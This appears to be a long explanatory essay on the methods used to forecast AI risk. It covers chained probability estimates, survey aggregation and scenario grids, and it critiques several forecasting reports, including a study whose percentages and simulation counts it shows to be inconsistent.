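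Listing alternatives can cause the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how someone can make an outcome look likely by listing many ways it could happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten independent routes to disaster a modest-looking 10%, the chance of at least one comes to 65%. If the true probability of each is 2%, the chance is 18%.

### Replies and checks

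The chain rule is valid, so an objection to multiplying hypotheses along a chain can only be about the probabilities people assign or the steps they treat as necessary. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and leaving those things unlisted doesn't make the outcome more likely. Carlsmith says that forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how much has to go right, or wrong, along the way.

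People overrate the probability of detailed stories when they aren't made to consider the parts separately. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to the Soviet Union invading Poland and the United States breaking off diplomatic relations with it than another group gave to the break in relations alone. A break must be at least as likely as an invasion and a break together, because it includes every case in which an invasion comes first. The invasion made the story easier to believe by supplying a reason for the break. A vivid account of an AI takeover could seem more likely than it is in the same way.

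A forecaster can test a chain by also estimating the final outcome directly. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether their multiplied answers differed from what they would have said directly. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay posted under the name Froolow, Bates asked 42 people for both a direct estimate and a multiplied one. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, assuming someone invents it and setting no deadline, so their figures aren't comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

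| Forecasters | Product of the steps | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bates's 42 respondents (averages) | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| The 14 who considered themselves experts (averages) | 29.6% | 39.1% |
| Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises (medians) | 0.2% | 1% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo on Carlsmith's premises | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland on Carlsmith's premises | 30% | 30% |

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who both later worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, were among Carlsmith's reviewers. In four of the five rows, the overall estimate is higher than the product, as we would expect if Yudkowsky's objection is right. But in Bates's survey, the only one of these with a direct estimate from every respondent, the overall figure is higher by only a quarter to a third. Lifland's total is probably just the product of his other estimates, as are the totals of most of the other reviewers, so their matching figures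 don't test the objection. A gap between the two numbers also doesn't show which one is wrong. Kokotajlo worried that the format would make his answer too low, but his direct estimate of 65% could equally be too high.

Another test is to write a chain for the opposite outcome. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also reviewed the report, thought survival was the outcome that required many things to go right. Suppose a forecaster thinks catastrophe requires three steps and gives each 70%, for a total of 34%. She also thinks survival requires three steps: researchers must find a reliable way to make AI safe, the leading companies must all use it, and governments must stop anyone else from ignoring it. If she gives each of these 70%, survival also gets 34%, which implies a 66% chance of catastrophe. The two estimates for catastrophe contradict each other, so she must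 have treated something as necessary that isn't. Perhaps some disasters don't need all three of her original steps, or people could survive without every company cooperating.

Carlsmith's appendix includes "positive" versions of his argument, which use the chance that each premise is false. They keep the same breakdown, so they give a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. A chain with different steps would be a stronger test because it is more likely to expose something he missed.

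Pessimistic chains deserve the same scrutiny. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a dialogue in which a pessimist argues that two dozen things might change once AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that developers' precautions have to work for all of them on the first try. If the precautions had a 90% chance of working for each change, they would have only an 8% chance of working for all of them. His opponent asks whether this is the multiple stage fallacy, which he complains about elsewhere. It would be if the changes had a common solution, because precautions that worked for the first ten would then be likely to work for the rest.

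### When the steps are themselves uncertain

Respondents in Bates's survey disagreed widely about some steps, and a single average for each step hides much of that disagreement. Bates therefore borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the answers and records the result. Bates repeated this 5,000 times.

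About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean was roughly 1.6%, far below the 18.7% that comes from multiplying the averages. Bates concluded that the risk is probably low, but that if it isn't, it is much higher than people expect.

A two-step example shows where the low numbers come from. Suppose each step has either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening, we think both values are equally likely, and learning about one step wouldn't change our estimate for the other.

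| Step one | Step two | How likely this combination is | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 25% | 81% |
| 90% | 10% | 25% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 25% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 1% |

Each step averages 50%, and the last column averages 25%, which is 50% × 50%. The mean of a product always equals the product of the means when the uncertainties are independent. But the median is 9%, because one low step makes the outcome unlikely and a high step can't make up for it, since multiplying by even 100% leaves the product unchanged. With six such steps, the mean would be 1.6% and the median 0.07%.

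Someone betting on the outcome should use the mean. In 400 situations like this one, we would expect about 100 of each combination, and the outcome would occur about 81 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 100 times, which is 25%. Someone who offered odds based on the 9% median would lose a lot of money. The median still correctly describes the risk in a typical case.

The comparison with aliens can obscure this. Bates quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates either ten billion civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is an even chance of an empty universe, so seeing nobody shouldn't surprise us. The average number of civilisations is a poor guide to the probability that there are any. In the AI case, we are averaging probabilities of the event itself, so their mean is the overall probability.

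Bates accepts that people can dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds. One commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* asked what would justify forming odds from a geometric mean over possible worlds. Another answered that it is often a good way to combine forecasts from equally informed people. But each of the 5,000 results mixes answers from up to six people, and perhaps nobody holds that combination of views, so the results may not be the rival opinions this defence assumes.

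A geometric mean also gives great weight to the lowest values. A single answer of 0% would reduce the result to zero, so Bates changed any 0% to 1% and any 100% to 99%. Changing 0% to 0.1% would be just as easy to defend, and would lower the geometric mean if anyone had answered 0%.

Mixing respondents' answers also affects the mean, because someone who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about others. Kokotajlo, for example, gave a higher probability than Carlsmith to all six premises. If the two steps in the table always had the same value, the outcome's probability would be either 81% or 1%, and the mean would be 41% instead of 25%. Mixing the answers removes this correlation, so Bates's method could understate the average risk.

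The spread of results helps in deciding what to investigate. In the two-step example, learning that step one has a 90% chance raises the overall probability from 25% to 45%, and learning that it has a 10% chance lowers the overall probability to 5%. Bates found that the question that best separated low-risk worlds from high-risk ones was whether a misaligned AI would go on to disempower humanity or people would contain it. Respondents as a whole gave disempowerment a 57% chance at that step, and the self-described experts gave it 76%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differed most on this step.

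### How much the objections change

None of the biases measured so far is big enough to explain the disagreements about AI risk. Doubling the superforecasters' median for each of the last three premises would raise their product only from 0.2% to 1.7%, still well below Carlsmith's original 5%. Estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers ranged from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). No plausible correction for the format would close that gap, because the two disagree about how AI and governments will behave.

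Failing to condition each step on the earlier ones could distort the result more in a long chain such as the one for 2043, whose steps share many causes. In the invented four-step example, the total rose from 6% to 33% once the forecaster accounted for the shared cause. Readers can't tell from the total alone whether a forecaster has done this, so she has to describe the world she is assuming at each step. For the chip factories, that means saying how much money AI is already making and who is investing it.

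The total also needs some probability added for routes outside the chain. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points to his 5% for other ways AI could seek and gain power. Lifland raises his estimate from 30% to between 35% and 40% when he includes every kind of existential catastrophe involving AI.

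## What happens when hypotheses are crossed to make scenarios?

A chain of hypotheses gives the probability of a single outcome, in which every step happens. To consider the other outcomes too, forecasters can cross the hypotheses by listing every combination of answers. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n yes-or-no questions, so five questions give 32, nine give 512, and 25 give more than 33 million. Adding events and dates to a combination turns it into a scenario. Forecasters then have to decide how likely each combination is and which few to keep, because hundreds of scenarios are too many to read.

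### Why separate probabilities aren't enough

Knowing the probability of each answer doesn't tell us the probability of a combination. *The Six Hypotheses* gives a 77.9% chance that a few powerful organisations will control AI and a 63.9% chance of a drift towards authoritarian government. These add up to 141.8%, so the two must overlap by at least 41.8 points. They can't both happen more often than the less likely one happens alone, so the overlap is at most 63.9%. The general rule for two events is:

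max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If the two events were independent, we could multiply their probabilities to get a 49.8% chance that both happen. The table shows what each assumption implies for all four combinations, treating the opposite pole of each question as simply its negation.

| Combination | Least overlap | Independent | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised and authoritarian | 41.8% | 49.8% | 63.9% |
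| Centralised, not authoritarian | 36.1% | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| Authoritarian, not centralised | 22.1% | 14.1% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 8.0% | 22.1% |

The three columns imply very different links between centralised AI and authoritarian drift. With the least overlap, the chance of authoritarian drift is 54% if AI is centralised and 100% if it isn't. With the most overlap, the chance is 82% if AI is centralised and 0% if it isn't. Someone who believes that centralised AI threatens democracy expects something like the last column, but the two original percentages don't support that expectation.

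One conditional probability is enough to choose between the columns. If authoritarian drift is 25 percentage points more likely with centralised AI than without it, the two conditional probabilities must be about 69% and 44% to keep the overall probability of drift at 63.9%. The chance of both is therefore 0.779 × 0.694, or 54%.

Larger grids need far more of this information. Six questions give 64 combinations whose probabilities must add up to 100%, so a forecaster has to supply 63 numbers, and the six separate probabilities provide only six. If she takes the more likely answer to each question in *The Six Hypotheses*, the chance that all six are right could be anything from 0% to 55.7%.

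### Thirty-two combinations, cut to five

Many scenario projects avoid this problem by not giving probabilities. One is the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which officials developed in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, its adoption and geopolitics. For each, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. They compared each outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

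Choosing for variety makes sense if the aim is to test policies. The five most likely combinations might be nearly identical, so a policy that worked in one would probably work in all of them. But readers can't assume that the five combinations chosen by vote are more likely than the eight that were not.

The June 2026 edition of the scenarios uses the same method, except that the Government Office for Science now treats job displacement as a sixth uncertainty instead of as part of adoption. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. A high score for access means that many people can use the best AI, and a high score for security means that it is safe.

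| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Splitting adoption and displacement into separate axes helps distinguish the Augmented Growth and Take-Off scenarios. Both score 4 for adoption, but Augmented Growth scores 2 for displacement and Take-Off scores 5. On a single combined axis, a high score could have meant either that firms used AI widely or that AI replaced their workers.

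The scores also record differences of degree, but six five-point scales allow 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Anyone who reads only five of these may see patterns that the officials didn't intend. For example, every scenario with a capability score of at least 3 has an adoption score of at least 4. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that AI could become very capable without firms using it much, perhaps because of legal or cultural barriers, but none of its scenarios describes this. Testing a policy against all five therefore wouldn't show a department how the policy performs in that case.

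Choosing the combinations systematically can prevent some of these gaps. For up to ten yes-or-no questions, six scenarios are enough to include every combination of answers to any two questions. The first scenario answers no to everything. Each question then gets a yes in a different set of three of the other five scenarios. Any two of these sets share at least one scenario, and each includes at least one that the other doesn't, so every pairing of yes and no appears. Five scenarios can do this for at most four questions. Some of the resulting combinations may be impossible or make poor stories, but the method shows which pairs a project has skipped.

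The Government Office for Science doesn't treat its scenarios as mutually exclusive, since the future could move from one to another. For instance, the outlook to 2040 in its Slow Burn scenario allows for a sudden breakthrough after the slowdown. But a forecaster can't sensibly divide 100% among scenarios that could all be partly true, and nobody can score her forecast afterwards, unless there is a rule for choosing a single scenario. Karger and colleagues used such a rule for their three scenarios of AI progress, choosing the one that best matches what happens.

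Leaving out probabilities discourages officials from preparing only for the most likely scenario, but it doesn't help them decide how much to spend. Suppose a retraining scheme costs £2 billion and would save £10 billion in the two scenarios with the most displacement, but nothing in the others. It is worth the money only if those two have a combined probability above 20%. An official with no better information might assign all five scenarios the same probability, and so assume 40% without having judged how likely those two are.

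The scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government so that officials can use them to test interventions. Anyone who later added probabilities would therefore also have to decide whether to assume that the government does nothing or to include the policies that the scenarios omit.

### Nine questions behind ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios that the think tank completed in April 2025, also gives no probabilities. Its two main variables are whether AI-automated research makes capability grow quickly or progress stays gradual, and whether a single actor dominates development or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

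In the "Plateau" scenario, for example, progress slows until a fictional company gambles on an enormous training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors pull out, but people gradually put cheap, modest AI to good use. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, hackers remove its safeguards, and cyberattacks spread. A scenario describing only 2030 would not show that both futures could follow from the same beginning. The split also suggests a yes-or-no hypothesis that forecasters could track: the next very large training run will bring a big improvement.

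Detail can make such stories too persuasive. For example, forecasters found a break in US–Soviet relations easier to believe when an invasion of Poland explained it. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* argues that scenarios meant to be accurate should follow the rules of probability rather than fiction. The Centre for Future Generations doesn't claim to predict the future, but its readers may still remember the vivid endings as the likely ones.

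The Centre for Future Generations explains that the five scenarios come from a grid of nine yes-or-no questions, whereas two variables with two values each would give only four combinations. One question is whether AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, will agree to binding limits on AI development. The two answers to each question are that something happens or that it does not, unlike the ends of the Government Office for Science's axes.

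The researchers began with 25 questions and dropped those they saw mainly as causes or consequences of the others. For example, they dropped the question about job losses because the answer depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes. This keeps the grid manageable, but it leaves no separate scenario in which AI is very autonomous and unemployment is low. The Government Office for Science instead gave job displacement its own axis.

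### What consistency checks remove

Both projects used morphological analysis to shrink their grids. Researchers list the possible answers to each question, pair each answer with the answers to every other question, and ask whether both could be true. If they reject a pair, they remove every combination that contains it. Nine yes-or-no questions have only 144 such pairs, so checking them is faster than judging 512 complete futures. Rejecting one pair removes a quarter of the grid, or 128 combinations.

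Ruling out a pair of answers removes 128 combinations at once. Nothing is lost if the two answers really do contradict each other, but if the pair is only unlikely, the discarded probabilities can add up. For example, a hundred combinations with a 0.2% chance each have a 20% chance between them.

The Centre for Future Generations gives four examples of combinations it removed, which together would reduce the grid from 512 combinations to 210. One example has three parts: a single developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and there is no international agreement. The researchers assumed that these couldn't all be true, which is correct if the front-runner is American, since it would then be at least a year ahead of every Chinese developer. But all three could be true if a French company were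 18 months ahead of everyone else and the best American developer were six months ahead of the best Chinese one. They could also be true if the front-runner were Chinese, provided that "less than a year ahead" includes being behind. Either outcome would surprise most forecasters, but a European government would want to have considered both.

Another example is an AI arms race between the US and China before AI can automate AI research. The Centre for Future Generations calls this unrealistic because governments probably wouldn't make AI a security priority without the rapid gains that automation would bring. But governments also race to build technologies before they know they're feasible, as the United States did when it started the Manhattan Project, partly because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first.

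The researchers also left out scenarios in which powerful open-weight models don't lead to large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is a reasonable way to choose scenarios, but it could mislead someone deciding whether to ban such models, because the scenarios show the harm the models might do but no future in which a ban would have given up their benefits without preventing large-scale misuse. The Plateau scenario partly fills this gap, since companies in it release older and smaller models that people use well.

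In the remaining and strangest example, the researchers set aside combinations in which AI can't automate its own research and nobody has a reliable way to align very advanced AI, because alignment matters less when AI is less capable. Both conditions were true in the real world when they began work in 2024. The Plateau scenario also seems to fit them, so the researchers probably meant that alignment didn't need a separate branch in such cases. Deleting a branch, unlike merging it with another, removes its probability from the grid. If the deleted combinations had a 40% chance and a reader scaled the rest up to total 100%, every remaining probability would be two-thirds too high.

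Judgements about consistency can also change. In the first edition of the UK scenarios, "AI Disrupts the Workforce" had an adoption score of 3, a combination that passed the checks in 2023. Officials raised the score to 5 for the 2026 edition because they decided that widespread job losses would require many more firms to use AI.

Outside review can restore some of the possibilities a project has excluded. The Centre for Future Generations first assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict. Some of its expert reviewers thought the rivals might settle into a long standoff instead, so the Centre wrote both endings.

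### Sixty-four scenarios with a probability each

*AI Futures* (2024), the web study that contains *The Six Hypotheses*, promises probabilities, which the other two projects leave out. Its author and institution names are placeholders, so it isn't evidence about AI. But it is a useful example of a probability grid because it includes enough numbers for readers to check it.

The study crosses six questions, each with two possible answers, to make 64 scenarios. It scores 120 sources to set the probability of each answer, adds 22 causal links between the answers, and simulates the years from 2025 to 2050. It then groups the scenarios into three "pathways".

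Its likeliest scenario has a probability of 11.6%, which it presents as a sign that the future is "genuinely open". Much of this result comes from the number of questions. The scenario takes the likelier answer to each one: rapid progress, no AGI, displacement, safe development, centralised control and authoritarian drift. Multiplying those six probabilities, as if the questions were independent, gives:

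0.911 × 0.557 × 0.749 × 0.597 × 0.779 × 0.639 = 0.113

That is already 11.3%, so the causal links and simulations changed the top figure by only about 0.3 percentage points. They may have changed other scenarios more.

Adding questions makes every scenario less likely, even when the forecaster is confident about each answer. Someone who is 90% sure of the answer to each of 20 independent questions gives her most likely scenario only a 12% chance, because 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. This is almost the same as the top figure in *AI Futures*, so a top figure that low doesn't show that a forecaster is undecided.

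Counting bits of information is a fairer way to compare them. The answers to her 20 questions would give about 9.4 bits, less than half of the possible 20. The answers to the six questions in *AI Futures* would give about 4.9 bits of a possible six, as much as learning which of 30 equally likely scenarios had happened. The study's probabilities do describe a very uncertain future, but a reader can't tell that from the 11.6%.

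The description of the top scenario is also wrong. *All 64 Scenarios Detailed*, an appendix to the study, gives the scenario a letter code whose last letter stands for authoritarian government, but the text beside it describes democratic institutions adapting. The probability matches the code, since replacing authoritarian government with democracy would lower the product to 6.4%. Anyone who read only the description would think that the study's most likely future was democratic.

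### Can a scenario be likelier than its parts?

Scenarios that all require democracy to survive can't together be more likely than democracy surviving. *AI Futures* gives democracy a 36.1% chance of surviving, but it gives 42% to "Adaptive Integration", a pathway in which democracy survives.

The appendix lists the answers that define each pathway, so we can test all three. The ceiling in the table is the highest probability a pathway could have given the study's figures, however the answers depend on one another.

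| Pathway | Required answers | Ceiling | If independent | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Integration | Rapid progress, democracy, and either safety or centralisation | 36.1% | 30.0% | 42% |
| Fragmented Disruption | Rapid progress, authoritarian drift, and either displacement or safety failures | 63.9% | 49.5% | 31% |
| Constrained Evolution | Slow progress, democracy, and either complementary jobs or distributed development | 8.9% | 1.3% | 27% |
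| None of these | Any other combination | | 19.2% | 0% |

Two of the three pathways have probabilities above their ceilings. The causal links may have raised the chance of democracy during the simulation, but *AI Futures* still reports 36.1% as one of its main findings. The links can't explain the excess for Constrained Evolution, because none of the 22 leads to the question about progress. The chance of slow progress should therefore have stayed at 8.9%, less than a third of the probability given to the pathway.

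The probabilities of the individual scenarios are also inconsistent. Those for all the scenarios with slow progress should add up to 8.9%, but three of them, the eighth, ninth and tenth on the appendix's list, add up to 9.46% on their own.

Part of the problem may be that the meaning changed. The original question was whether AI will run into "fundamental barriers", but the study describes Constrained Evolution as a world where people deliberately slow AI down, which they could do even if no technical barrier existed. Deliberate restraint might well deserve a probability above 8.9%, but it would need a separate question.

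The three pathways also leave out some futures, although the study claims that they cover everything. None of them includes an authoritarian government with slow progress, or one with rapid, safe progress that creates more jobs than it destroys. If the questions were independent, the omitted futures would have a combined probability of about 19%.

*AI Futures* supports the pathway figures by dividing 266,240 "temporal combinations" into groups of 111,821, 82,534 and 71,885. These counts are exactly what you get by taking 42%, 31% and 27% of the total and rounding to the nearest whole number, so the study may have calculated them from the percentages. Either way, counting combinations doesn't measure probability, because an unlikely combination counts as much as a likely one. For example, slow progress appears in half of the 64 scenarios, although the study gives it only an 8.9% chance.

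Some entries don't fit the grid. The fifth-ranked scenario has the letter M where the code should indicate either democratic or authoritarian government, and its description calls this "mixed governance". Mixed governance is plausible, but the study has no probability for it because the probabilities of democratic and authoritarian government already add up to 100%.

### One job loss, two descriptions

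The names of the poles can mislead readers even when the arithmetic is right. *AI Futures* gives "mass displacement" a 74.9% chance and says it would mean losing 21.4% of jobs by 2050. It also divides that loss by 25 years to get 0.86% a year, which it calls historically normal. A politician could cite the label to demand emergency measures, or the annual rate to argue that nothing unusual is happening.

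The comparison with history is weak too. The study gives 0.7% a year for an earlier transition, which it calls the Industrial Revolution in one chapter and the Agricultural Revolution in another. The two were thousands of years apart, so readers can't tell which one to compare with AI.

The study first uses 21.4% as its forecast for jobs in general, then as the result if AI displaces workers, and later as the loss in the Adaptive Integration pathway only. The other two pathways have losses of 38.2% and 13.5%. Weighting all three by their stated probabilities gives an average of 24.5%, so 21.4% can't also be the overall forecast. To compare scenarios, a reader needs to know the number attached to each label and the assumptions used to produce it.

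### What more simulations can and can't improve

*AI Futures* advertises 1.3 billion simulated futures. Its chapter on research design multiplies 64 scenarios by 26 years, 5,000 runs and four models, and reports 1,331,478,896. The correct product is 33,280,000, about 40 times smaller. Another chapter describes 5,000 runs for each of 266,240 combinations, which would make about 1.33 billion, so the advertised total may come from that calculation instead.

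The larger number would hardly matter even if it were right. When a simulation draws scenarios at random, more runs reduce the random error. With 5,000 independent runs, a probability of 11.6% has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points. With 33 million, the error is about 0.006 points, already far smaller than anyone needs.

The inputs are much less certain. *AI Futures* puts the chance that AGI won't arrive at 55.7%, plus or minus 16.9 points. Varying only that number within its margin moves the product for the top scenario between 7.9% and 14.7%. At the lower end, the otherwise identical scenario in which AGI arrives overtakes it, at 12.4%. Running the simulation for longer would not narrow this range.

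The study's scoring of sources adds another error that simulations can't remove. Each question starts at 50%, and each source moves the log-odds by its quality score minus 0.5, multiplied by its relevance. The sources that support rapid progress have an average quality of 0.774. Ten fully relevant sources of that quality, all supporting a hypothesis, would raise its probability to 94%. Twenty would raise it to 99.6%, even if they all repeated the findings of one original study.
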